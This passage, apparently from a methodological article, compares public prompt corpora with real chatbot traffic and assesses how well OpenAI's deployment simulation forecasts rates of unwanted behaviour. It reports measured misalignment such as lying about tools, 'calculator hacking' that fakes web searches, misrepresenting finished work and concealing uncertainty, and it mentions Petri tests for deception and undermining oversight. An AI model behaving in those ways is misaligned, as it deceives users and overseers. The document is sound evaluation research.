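| WildChat-4.8M and ShareChat | 90.3% | 0.81 |
| Arena 2025 and HH-RLHF | 96.5% | 0.93 |
| ShareGPT and HH-RLHF | 97.1% | 0.94 |

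With 14,000 test conversations per pair, chance affects these accuracies by less than one percentage point. The distance between WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M is at least 0.70 when measured with a classifier on the text, but only 0.26 when measured by OpenAI's categories. Suh and Chang removed templates and other languages, so the comparison is not exact, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The two logs evidently differ more within the categories than in how often each category occurs.

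LMSYS-Chat-1M and the Arena set were collected from the same website two years apart, yet the classifier could tell them apart 77% of the time. The site's interface, its visitors and people's habits had all changed, and the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. A corpus from 2023 can therefore differ a lot from what the same service's users send now, even if it matched their prompts well when it was new.

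Suh and Chang varied a classifier's input to find out what distinguishes WildChat-1M, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat from one another. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User messages, markers removed | 72.5% |
| The same, with assistant responses | 94.2% |
| The same, with markers restored | 78.7% |
| User messages in lower case | 71.9% |
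| Opening message only | 68.8% |
| Number of turns and user words only | 38.8% |

Most of the detectable difference between written prompts and what users send is in the opening message, so it affects even tests that use single prompts. Length and capital letters explain very little of the difference. When Suh and Chang trained the language model along with the final layer, classification accuracy rose from 72.5% to 79.3%, so the distances in the earlier table are probably underestimates too.

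### What remains after matching the subjects

If a corpus has too much programming, a researcher might remove some of it until the subjects match those of real queries. Suh and Chang tested how much this helps. They used a language model to label what users wanted done, what the conversation was about and how follow-up messages related to earlier ones. For each pair of corpora, they then selected subsets of equal size with the same shares of every label, the same average number of turns and the same average message length, and trained a new classifier.

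| Pair | Accuracy before matching | After matching | Distance is still at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% | 0.50 |
| WildChat-1M and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% | 0.66 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% | 0.55 |

Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The labels were broad, with nine groups for task and nine for subject, so differences within groups remained. Matching each label separately also leaves combinations unmatched. For example, two corpora can have the same shares of technology prompts and role-play prompts even if only one has role play about technology.

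The reverse procedure worked much better. Suh and Chang ignored the labels and chose subsets of LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT that had the same distribution of classifier scores. This reduced the distance between the two corpora in the tasks users set from 0.13 to 0.016, close to the 0.013 between random halves of one corpus. The classifier's scores therefore reflect most of what the labels describe, as well as much that the labels don't cover.

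Some of the remaining differences may be harmless formatting habits. They matter to a researcher measuring a behaviour only if they change how the model responds, and evidence on writing style suggests that they can. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the questions in three benchmarks as 1,200 invented people might phrase them, and checked that each version still contained the information needed for the answer. The benchmarks covered questions about a conversation, common sense and programming for data analysis. Ten models then answered the rewritten questions.

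Truong and colleagues compared the quarter of personas whose versions got the best results with the quarter whose versions got the worst. For one model, Qwen-3-32b, accuracy fell from 78% to 73% on common sense and from 18% to 12% on programming. They report average differences across the models of 11 and 28 percentage points on the two benchmarks. Those figures look more like relative changes, since a drop from 18% to 12% is 6 points but a third of the higher accuracy.

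The rewritten prompts that got the best results used technical language, complex sentences and many nouns, while those that got the worst had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty. Fourteen personas were in the worst quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models, and nine of them were described as people who had not finished high school. Typos can't explain the difference, because the rewriting model had instructions to use correct American English.

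These are a language model's ideas of how such people write, and Truong and colleagues caution that real members of these groups may write quite differently. The study therefore doesn't measure how far benchmark style is from real users' style. It also measured correct answers rather than unwanted behaviour. But it shows that p(x) can change when a prompt's content stays the same, so a written corpus that covers the right subjects could still give the wrong rate. OpenAssistant runs some risk of this because its volunteers had to write clear requests without errors.

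### Simulated users take on the habits of their corpus

Some researchers now test chatbots with simulated users, which are language models trained on recorded conversations to write the user's side. Suh and Chang trained one on each of the seven collections to see whether the choice of collection affects the results. They gave pairs of simulated users the same goals, from a third collection, and let them talk to the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations could tell which collection a simulated user was trained on 59% to 75% of the time, depending on the pair. After training on simulated conversations, it was right 63% to 92% of the time.

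The simulated users also brought 100 school mathematics problems and 100 programming problems to two assistants, with five conversations per problem. They could write only 3 to 25 words at a time and couldn't copy the problem, so they had to reveal it gradually, which kept success rates low. Qwen2.5-14B solved 9.6% of the mathematics problems with a simulated user trained on WildChat-1M and 26.8% with one trained on ShareChat, 2.8 times as many.

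The comparison between assistants also depended on which collection the simulated user was trained on. With the WildChat-1M user, Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same on mathematics, at 9.6% and 10.0%. With the ShareGPT user, Qwen scored 24.8% and Llama 14.4%.

This is more direct evidence than the classifier's accuracy that the choice of corpus matters, because it concerns a measured outcome. But it doesn't apply directly to a fixed set of prompts. A simulated user can omit a necessary number or end the conversation too soon, and small differences in its behavior add up over several turns. Researchers who send recorded opening messages to a model avoid these particular errors.

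### Why HH-RLHF stands out

HH-RLHF was by far the easiest collection to recognise. In the seven-way test, the classifier correctly identified 86.0% of its conversations, compared with an average of 48% for the other six and 25.7% for WildChat-4.8M. HH-RLHF is also the only one of the seven whose writers were paid to write on request, which might suggest, but does not establish, that elicited prompts are easy to tell from organic ones.

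But Suh and Chang pooled the helpfulness dialogues with the red-team ones, so the classifier could have recognised the collection by its attacks. The published numbers allow a rough check. About 44,000 of the comparisons are red-team ones, and 145,740 records remained after filtering, so red-team dialogues made up at most about 30% of the pool. Suppose the 50,000 sampled conversations had the same share and the classifier recognised every red-team dialogue. To reach 86% overall, it must then have recognised

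(0.86 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 80%

of the helpfulness dialogues. That is still far above the average for the other collections, so the attacks can't be the main reason that HH-RLHF stands out.

It is harder to say whether elicitation is the reason. A few dozen regulars wrote most of the helpfulness dialogues, and a classifier can learn to recognise their habits. The dialogues also date from before ChatGPT. The simulated user trained on HH-RLHF predicted that collection's user messages better than any other simulated user predicted those in its own training collection, but it did worst on all six of the other collections. This fits the idea of a narrow group of writers, and Suh and Chang suggest that the crowdworkers' prompts may be formulaic.

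To separate these explanations, a test would need to use only the helpfulness dialogues and at least one other elicited corpus with many more writers. OpenAssistant is an obvious candidate, but it was not among the seven collections. Suh and Chang required collections to record conversations with a language model and to provide 50,000 conversations after filtering. OpenAssistant meets neither requirement, because volunteers wrote most of its assistant replies and it has too few English conversations. Dolly also meets neither.

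### Climate questions written for a test

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) shows how far purpose-written questions can differ from real ones on the same subject. It compares 6,070 queries about climate change that people had sent to chatbots with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark of climate knowledge. Half of the user queries came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and half from a French service that specialises in climate questions. A language model labelled each question with up to three of 25 topics, along with what the user wanted and what form the answer should take.

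Atmospheric science dominates the benchmark, where its share is about 63 percentage points higher than among real queries. The total variation distance between the two mixes of topics is at least as large as the difference in any one category, so it is at least about 0.63, twice the distance between ChatGPT and the public logs on OpenAI's categories. Real users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covers. About 60% of the benchmark's questions ask for a fact, about 40 percentage points more than among real queries. Real users more often wanted advice or help writing something.

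These differences in purpose remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science. As in Suh and Chang's experiment, correcting the topics would not have removed the differences.

ClimaQA is an extreme case because language models generated its questions from graduate textbooks, and experts checked one part of them. Some of its questions are multiple choice, which few people would type into a chatbot. When a project asks volunteers for everyday requests, their prompts should be much closer to what users send. The result is more relevant to corpora built from exams and textbooks, such as the mathematics and science sets that researchers use to measure false alarms.

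Liu and colleagues also looked at 1,023 questions from climate forums on Reddit. The topics were similar to those in the chatbot queries, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85. These figures make the topics sound closer than they are, since ChatGPT and WildChat have a cosine similarity of 0.81 on OpenAI's 23 categories despite a distance of 0.32. Still, people with a question of their own seem to raise much the same climate topics whether they ask a chatbot or a forum, and a forum may be a better source of realistic questions than a textbook.

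### Adversarial benchmarks as a contrast

AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, so their prompts are not supposed to resemble ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using a neural embedding model and an older method based on word counts. With the neural embeddings, the average similarity was 0.19 among prompts within the benchmarks and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Word counts gave almost the same figures.

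The averages mainly show that the benchmarks are narrow. Prompts in any specialised set will be more similar to each other than to a broad mixture, even if they come from that mixture. Cooking questions taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, would presumably be more similar to each other than to the rest of the log. Kaur also used two measures that compare whole distributions, and these confirmed that the benchmarks differ from the user queries. But the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so these distances can't be used to rank how "unrealistic" each set is.

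Kaur limits the conclusion to ordinary traffic. Real deployments also receive deliberate attacks, and the benchmarks might be close to those. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur was not aware of one. A distance always refers to a particular part of deployment. A corpus of harmless volunteer prompts can be close to most of a chatbot's traffic and still have nothing in common with the small part in which a rare harmful behaviour occurs.

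### Finding the distance for OpenAssistant

The researcher with 10,000 OpenAssistant prompts can compare their categories with ChatGPT's without access to private conversations. OpenAI has published the shares and most of the instructions for its classifiers, so she can have a language model label her prompts in the same way and calculate the distance d. With 10,000 prompts, chance would add less than 0.02 to d even if the two mixes were identical. A result well below 0.32 would mean that, on these categories, the volunteers' prompts were closer to those of ChatGPT's users than the prompts in either public log are. This is quite possible, because LAION asked for prompts about everyday needs, while the logs attracted people who wanted to write fiction or test models.

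OpenAssistant's respondents, 89% of them men, were much closer in gender balance to the ChatGPT users of early 2023 than to those of 2025. According to Chatterji and colleagues, in ChatGPT's first few months about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine first names. By June 2025, the share was 48%. Age is less of a concern, because the median respondent was 26 and people under 26 sent nearly half of adults' ChatGPT messages.

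To look for differences within categories, she could train a classifier to separate OpenAssistant's prompts from opening messages in WildChat, using the same language and period for both and removing duplicates and privacy markers. Several thousand prompts from each should be plenty, since Suh and Chang's three-way classifier reached 65.3% accuracy with 400 training conversations per collection. But she couldn't conclude much from high accuracy alone, because organic logs are also easy to tell apart. She would need a baseline, such as a classifier's accuracy at separating WildChat messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M messages sent in the same months of 2023. If OpenAssistant were much easier to separate from WildChat than LMSYS-Chat-1M is, that would suggest that its volunteers' prompts differ from real queries more than real queries differ between services.

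## How well rates measured on public prompts predict rates in deployment

To find out how wrong a rate measured on a corpus is, someone has to measure the same behaviour on real traffic, which requires access to that traffic. Even a large distance between the corpus and the traffic doesn't show the size of the error. Academic researchers made this comparison on a small scale in 2023 for response quality, and OpenAI made it on a much larger scale in 2026 for unwanted behaviour.

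### AlpacaFarm's agreement on rankings

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a public set of test prompts that would rank models as real users' prompts do. They had prompts from a public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot, but the demo's terms of use did not allow them to publish these. Using the demo's prompts as a guide, they instead combined 805 prompts from five public test sets: Self-Instruct (252), OpenAssistant (188), Koala (156), Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (129) and Vicuna (80).

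To check the result, the paper tests 11 systems on these prompts and on 200 prompts from the demo. A panel of 13 simulated annotators, built from language models with varying instructions, compared each response with one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. A system's win-rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. The win-rates on the two sets of prompts had a squared correlation (r²) of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.98, but that compares simulated with human feedback, not the two sets of prompts.

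The conditions favoured a high correlation. On the public set, win-rates ranged from 11% for a model with no instruction training to 79% for GPT-4, and almost any reasonable set of prompts would rank those two correctly. The demo had also guided the choice of prompts, so it was not an independent test. Dubois and colleagues found that combining several sources was important for matching the demo, so OpenAssistant's prompts alone might have matched it less well.

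They also picked the 200 demo prompts by hand, leaving out personal information, unsafe requests and questions about the chatbot itself. Questions about the chatbot are probably among the most important prompts for measuring how often it claims human experiences.

Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the rates match. If a corpus made every model's rate ten times too low, neither the correlation nor the order of the models would change.

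Rates of rare behaviours are also harder to compare than win-rates. Every prompt contributes to a win-rate, because the annotators always prefer one of the two responses. A behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of responses would appear, on average, less than once in 200 responses.

### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

OpenAI can check rates directly because it has the traffic. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

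1. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep the prefix that ends with each one.
2. They discard everything after the prefix and have the unreleased model write the next response, in an environment as close to ChatGPT as they can make it. This is a replay.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A judge model with fixed instructions labels the new responses for each listed behaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
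5. After the release, the same judge labels the new model's responses to real users, and the team compares the two rates.

The forecast therefore uses the new model's chance of misbehaving on each prompt, but the old model's mix of prompts.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment, and about 200,000 each come from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly kinds of misaligned conduct, such as lying about tools, and they include the behaviour our researcher is studying, claims of real-world experiences.

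The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered those publicly in early March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The same judge labels both the replayed and the deployed responses, so the study tests only whether a replay predicts how often the judge flags responses in deployment. If the judge missed half of the real cases in both sets, the forecast could look perfect even though each measured rate was half the true rate.

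### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

OpenAI's usual safety tests, which it calls Challenging Prompts, consist of production conversations selected because earlier models handled them badly. They are a useful comparison because they also come from real users. Williams and colleagues compared how well deployment simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. Over three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%).

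Part of this gap comes from extremism, which accounts for 3 of the 13 changes. None of the models gave an unsafe response to the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change, and the team counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. If we also include the small changes, simulation scores 20 out of 27 and Challenging Prompts 16. Simulation is still more accurate, but its lead is smaller than in the headline percentages.

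Challenging Prompts give much worse direct estimates of prevalence, though OpenAI never intended them for that purpose. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 21% of its responses to the relevant prompts and in 0.063% of its responses in production, so the selection of prompts raised the rate by a factor of about 330.

A deliberately difficult test can also show a change that doesn't appear in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on its August update to ChatGPT, describes simulated conversations in which an adversarial user talks about self-harm. The share of unsafe responses rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase in trials with real users and is still investigating the discrepancy.

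### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5x. Multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 15 or 6.7 is off by 1.5x when the true rate is 10. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is partly because rates vary widely between behaviours, so any method that predicts far more fabricated facts than extremism will get a high correlation.

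A more demanding comparison is with the simplest forecast, that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as cases per 100,000 responses, with errors calculated from the published rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x | 1.2x |
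| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04x | 3.2x |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x | 3.2x |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2x | 1.4x |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3x | 2.6x |

Over all 20 behaviours, the median error is about 1.5x for both methods. The worst error is 21x for simulation and about 5x for assuming no change.

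The preregistered test gave the same verdict. It scored each forecast by how surprising the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast p and k flagged responses out of N, the score is

−[k · log p + (N − k) · log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Three behaviours largely determined the average, because this score penalises errors on common behaviours most heavily. Simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It would have remained slightly behind even without calculator hacking.

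Williams and colleagues emphasise that simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5x. These cases matter most for a decision to release a model, but looking only at them favours simulation, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5x for each one. For the other nine behaviours, assuming no change was wrong by less than 1.5x and had the smaller error for six. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will be in which group.

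Williams and colleagues report that, after seeing the outcomes, they found a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts and a programming error in the rates they had derived from Challenging Prompts. Correcting these errors made simulation look worse in both comparisons. Simulation still predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmed because they made the correction after seeing the data.

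### Wrong prompts or a wrong environment

A forecast can fail because users of the new model send different prompts, or because the replay environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Let r(5.4→5.2) be GPT-5.4's rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) its rate on prefixes from its own traffic, and r(5.4) its actual rate in production. Then

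r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket changes only the prefixes. The second keeps the model and the source of the prefixes the same, so apart from chance, any difference there comes from the environment. The two can cancel, so the forecast is exactly right if the first is 2 and the second is 0.5.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, so this behaviour may depend on details of how the tool works. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed responses with different software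 from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since corrected.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a July release, suggests that this helped. When the company replayed GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes, the median environment error was 1.2x, and most of the remaining error was consistent with chance. The check covered only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether simulation now works for calculator hacking. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

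For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, rather than with production, so that errors common to both would cancel out. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. An outside researcher can compare two models the same way, but she won't learn either model's actual rate.

Even if a corpus matched the prompts in deployment exactly, the rate measured on it could be several times too high or too low. An evaluator can't measure this error without knowing the deployment rate, which is what she is trying to estimate.

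Production rates also change over time. For the typical behaviour, they varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt and other settings during these periods, so users' prompts may explain only part of the variation. Williams and colleagues concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent prefixes instead of several weeks' worth. A public corpus that is years old has no recent prefixes to use.

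A replay also tests only one response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The interaction may matter more for other outcomes. *ChatBench* (2025) gives people benchmark questions to answer with a model's help, and studies where their accuracy differs from that of the model alone.

### Replaying WildChat instead of private conversations

The prefixes in a deployment simulation can be public. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response, and compared the resulting rates with those in production. Of the published studies described here, this comes closest to what our researcher needs, because it uses public prompts and checks the rates against actual use.

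Rates measured on WildChat prompts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for recent production data. At 2.44x, a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a true rate of about 4 or 24, and since this is an average, some errors were much larger. Using WildChat to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.0025). Some of those models probably had rates so similar that they would be hard to order even with a good test.

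Sheahan and Carroll report larger errors in their companion post, which adds o3 and GPT-5. It also adds biological risk to the list of behaviours and leaves out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors. The next table shows both sets of results.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
| Behaviours | 20 | 19 |
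| Overall error with WildChat | 2.44x on average | 95% of predictions within 1.04 orders of magnitude (about 11x) |
| Error on misalignment, judge reads the model's reasoning | 2.5x | 3.6x |
| Error on misalignment, judge does not | 3.1x | 4.0x |
| Comparing models | Right for 63.9% of pairs | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

The figures of 2.44x and 11x are compatible because 2.44x is the average error, while 11x is the range that covers nearly all predictions. Sheahan and Carroll also describe WildChat's errors as 1.86 times those of production data, whereas 2.44 divided by 1.75 is only 1.4. They compare WildChat with replays of each model's own traffic, which should be more accurate than replays of its predecessor's.

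If the true order of five models is A, B, C, D, E and a test ranks them B, A, D, E, C, the rank correlation is 0.6, which is close to 0.57. Such a test would help somewhat to tell the best models from the worst, but would be a poor basis for saying that one model is slightly better than another.

Old prompts can still reveal new behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, long after WildChat users wrote their prompts, but GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat prompts as in deployment. The behaviour depends on the new model, and the old conversations evidently contained enough requests that trigger it.

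### Behaviour connected with tools and long tasks

Rates measured on WildChat predicted deployment rates least accurately for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, where a model works through a task in many steps with tools. These are fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting finished work and falsely promising to work in the background. WildChat contains little agentic use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

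Sheahan and Carroll write that the errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. It is hard to reconcile this figure with the others in the post. The six belong to a group of eight misalignment behaviours with an average error of 3.6x. No multiplicative error can be below 1, so if 3.6x is an ordinary average with equal weights, the six can average at most

(8 × 3.6 − 2 × 1) / 6 ≈ 4.5

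which can't be 37 times any other error. The two figures must therefore come from different calculations. For instance, an average of logarithms would reduce the influence of a few enormous misses, while an ordinary average of unadjusted ratios would not. The post doesn't explain the difference. It does give a second measure, based on the same kind of score as the preregistered test, on which the six also did significantly worse. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the factor of 37.

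Claims of real-world experiences are not among the six, which is good news for our researcher. But she has another disadvantage, because OpenAI's judge normally reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) when checking for the misalignment behaviours, and companies seldom give outsiders access to this text. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the judge, the average error rose only from 2.5x to 3.1x, a difference that chance could explain. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling in the post's analysis, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

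Access to the reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning is a poorer guide to what it is doing.

### WildChat and Petri rank models alike

OpenAI can't compare WildChat with other companies' production traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented multi-turn conversations. The judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had no list of behaviours to look for and flagged any response it considered misaligned.

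Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.973). This agreement is surprising because Petri's scenarios target serious misconduct, such as deception or undermining human oversight, while WildChat consists largely of brief everyday chats. Some models in the Petri chart were unlabeled, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred their names from release dates.

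Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also be less inclined to serious misconduct. WildChat results would then indicate something important that its prompts don't directly test. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failings, such as complying too readily or making things up. Both tests would then measure general quality, and neither would be very informative about rare, serious misconduct. Comparing WildChat results with Petri's scores for individual kinds of serious misconduct might help decide between the two explanations.

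Release dates may also explain part of the agreement between the two sets of scores. Both show a similar trend over time, and any two tests on which newer models do better will tend to rank models alike, even if they measure different things. A fairer comparison would use models released at about the same time.

Another concern is that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour responses that follow OpenAI's policies. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preference, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

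Neither ranking uses production data from all four companies. Even if the two rankings agree closely, they can't show how often any of these models misbehaves in ordinary use.

### What this means for a volunteer-written corpus

OpenAI tested its own models with its own judge on traffic that nobody else can inspect, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison with production. It did publish several results that were unfavourable to its method, which makes the study more credible. OpenAI also ran the WildChat prompts through the same safety systems and sampling software that it used for its production measurements, so a researcher using the API would probably have larger errors than those in the table.

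WildChat may also be an unusually good guide to OpenAI's models, because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it might be a poorer guide to other companies' models and encourage those companies to run the test on their own traffic.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of OpenAssistant or any other volunteer-written corpus. AlpacaFarm's test set included OpenAssistant prompts, but the paper compared which responses annotators preferred, not how often models behaved in a given way. OpenAI compared rates of unwanted behaviour, but used real users' queries with their conversation history. OpenAssistant's opening prompts could predict deployment rates less accurately than WildChat's, because volunteers had to write them clearly and without repetition. For some behaviours they could be more accurate, because WildChat's service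 attracted so many people who wanted fiction.

Without such a test, our researcher has little reason to claim that her corpus is more accurate than OpenAI found WildChat to be. If she applied the range that contained 95% of WildChat's predictions, her hypothetical rate of 0.3% would correspond to a deployment rate of about 0.03% to 3.3%. This range could be too narrow, since OpenAI derived it from different prompts, its own models and a better environment.

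She could run a rough test, because Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.4's production rates. While the API still offers that model, she could send it the English OpenAssistant prompts and count how often it claims to have had real-world experiences. At the production rate of 34.5 per 100,000, the 22,079 prompts would give about eight cases. Finding 80 would mean that the corpus, the API or her judge differed substantially from OpenAI's set-up. To find out which, she could run WildChat prompts through the same API and judge. A similar excess would suggest that the difference came from the API or the judge, while a rate close to production would suggest that it came from the OpenAssistant prompts.

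## Correcting for a different mix of prompts, and how many prompts are needed

A researcher who knows how the mix of requests in her corpus differs from the mix in a deployment can correct for the difference by giving some prompts more weight than others. Pollsters who reach too few young people do the same by giving extra weight to the answers of those they do reach. Reweighting removes one source of error, but it usually makes the estimate less precise. Measuring rare behaviours takes many prompts even without reweighting.

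### Reweighting by category

Let r_P(k) be the rate of a behaviour among deployment prompts in category k, and r_Q(k) its rate among corpus prompts in the same category. The deployment rate is the average of the category rates, with each category counted as often as it occurs:

r(P) = Σ P(k) · r_P(k)

An outsider can't measure r_P(k), but she can measure r_Q(k), and OpenAI has published the shares P(k) for ChatGPT. The reweighted estimate combines the two:

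r_w = Σ P(k) · r_Q(k)

This is the same as giving every corpus prompt in category k a weight of P(k)/Q(k) and taking the weighted average.

The estimate equals r(P) if every category that occurs in deployment also occurs in the corpus, and if the corpus prompts within each category produce the behaviour as often as the deployment prompts do. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes both assumptions in its method for calculating deployment-weighted scores (it uses Q for the deployment, the reverse of the notation here).

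Health questions make up 1.1% of WildChat and 5.7% of ChatGPT's traffic, according to the shares that Chang and colleagues compiled. Suppose a model shows some unwanted behaviour in 2% of its responses to health questions and in 0.1% of its other responses. Then

unweighted: 0.011 × 2% + 0.989 × 0.1% ≈ 0.12%

reweighted: 0.057 × 2% + 0.943 × 0.1% ≈ 0.21%

Without the correction, WildChat would give little more than half of the deployment rate.

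The total error of an unweighted estimate splits into two parts:

r(P) − r(Q) = Σ [P(k) − Q(k)] · r_Q(k) + Σ P(k) · [r_P(k) − r_Q(k)]

Reweighting removes the first sum, which comes from the different mix of categories, but not the second, which comes from differences within categories.

If 2% of deployment prompts fall into categories missing from the corpus, such as those OpenAssistant's rules excluded, the true rate could be up to two percentage points higher than the contribution from the other 98%.

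*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings, in addition to the usual average and a separate test of rare failures. To calculate the weighted scores, benchmark makers would need to label their prompts by type, and somebody would need to publish the mix of prompt types in each setting. OpenAI's figures could be used for ChatGPT, but they end in June 2025 and exclude business users.

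### What reweighting costs in precision

Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on the few prompts with large weights. If prompt i has weight w_i, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

This is roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision. It equals the actual number when all weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven.

In a random sample of 10,000 WildChat prompts, about 110 would be about health. To raise their share from 1.1% to 5.7%, each would get a weight of 5.7/1.1 ≈ 5.2, and each of the other prompts a weight of 94.3/98.9 ≈ 0.95. The effective sample size would then be about 8,400. Reweighting by all 23 of OpenAI's categories would reduce it to about 5,700. For a sample of the same size from LMSYS-Chat-1M, reweighting by all 23 would reduce it to about 5,500.

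But the formula assumes that the behaviour is about equally variable in every category, and here it is concentrated in health, which is heavily weighted. At a rate of 2%, the 110 health prompts would produce about two cases, each of which adds 0.05 percentage points to the estimate. The 95% margin around the reweighted 0.21% is about ±0.16 percentage points, compared with ±0.09 for 10,000 prompts drawn directly from ChatGPT. For this behaviour, the 10,000 WildChat prompts therefore give an estimate only as precise as about 3,100 prompts from ChatGPT would.

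A researcher with a large corpus can avoid much of this loss by choosing more prompts from the important category and giving each one less weight. With about 2,100 health prompts and 7,900 others, the margin in this example would shrink to about 0.07 percentage points, slightly smaller than a random sample of the real traffic would give. WildChat has more than enough health questions for this, but a small volunteer corpus may have too few. The researcher also needs to know roughly which categories show the behaviour most often before choosing the prompts, and a small trial run could provide that.

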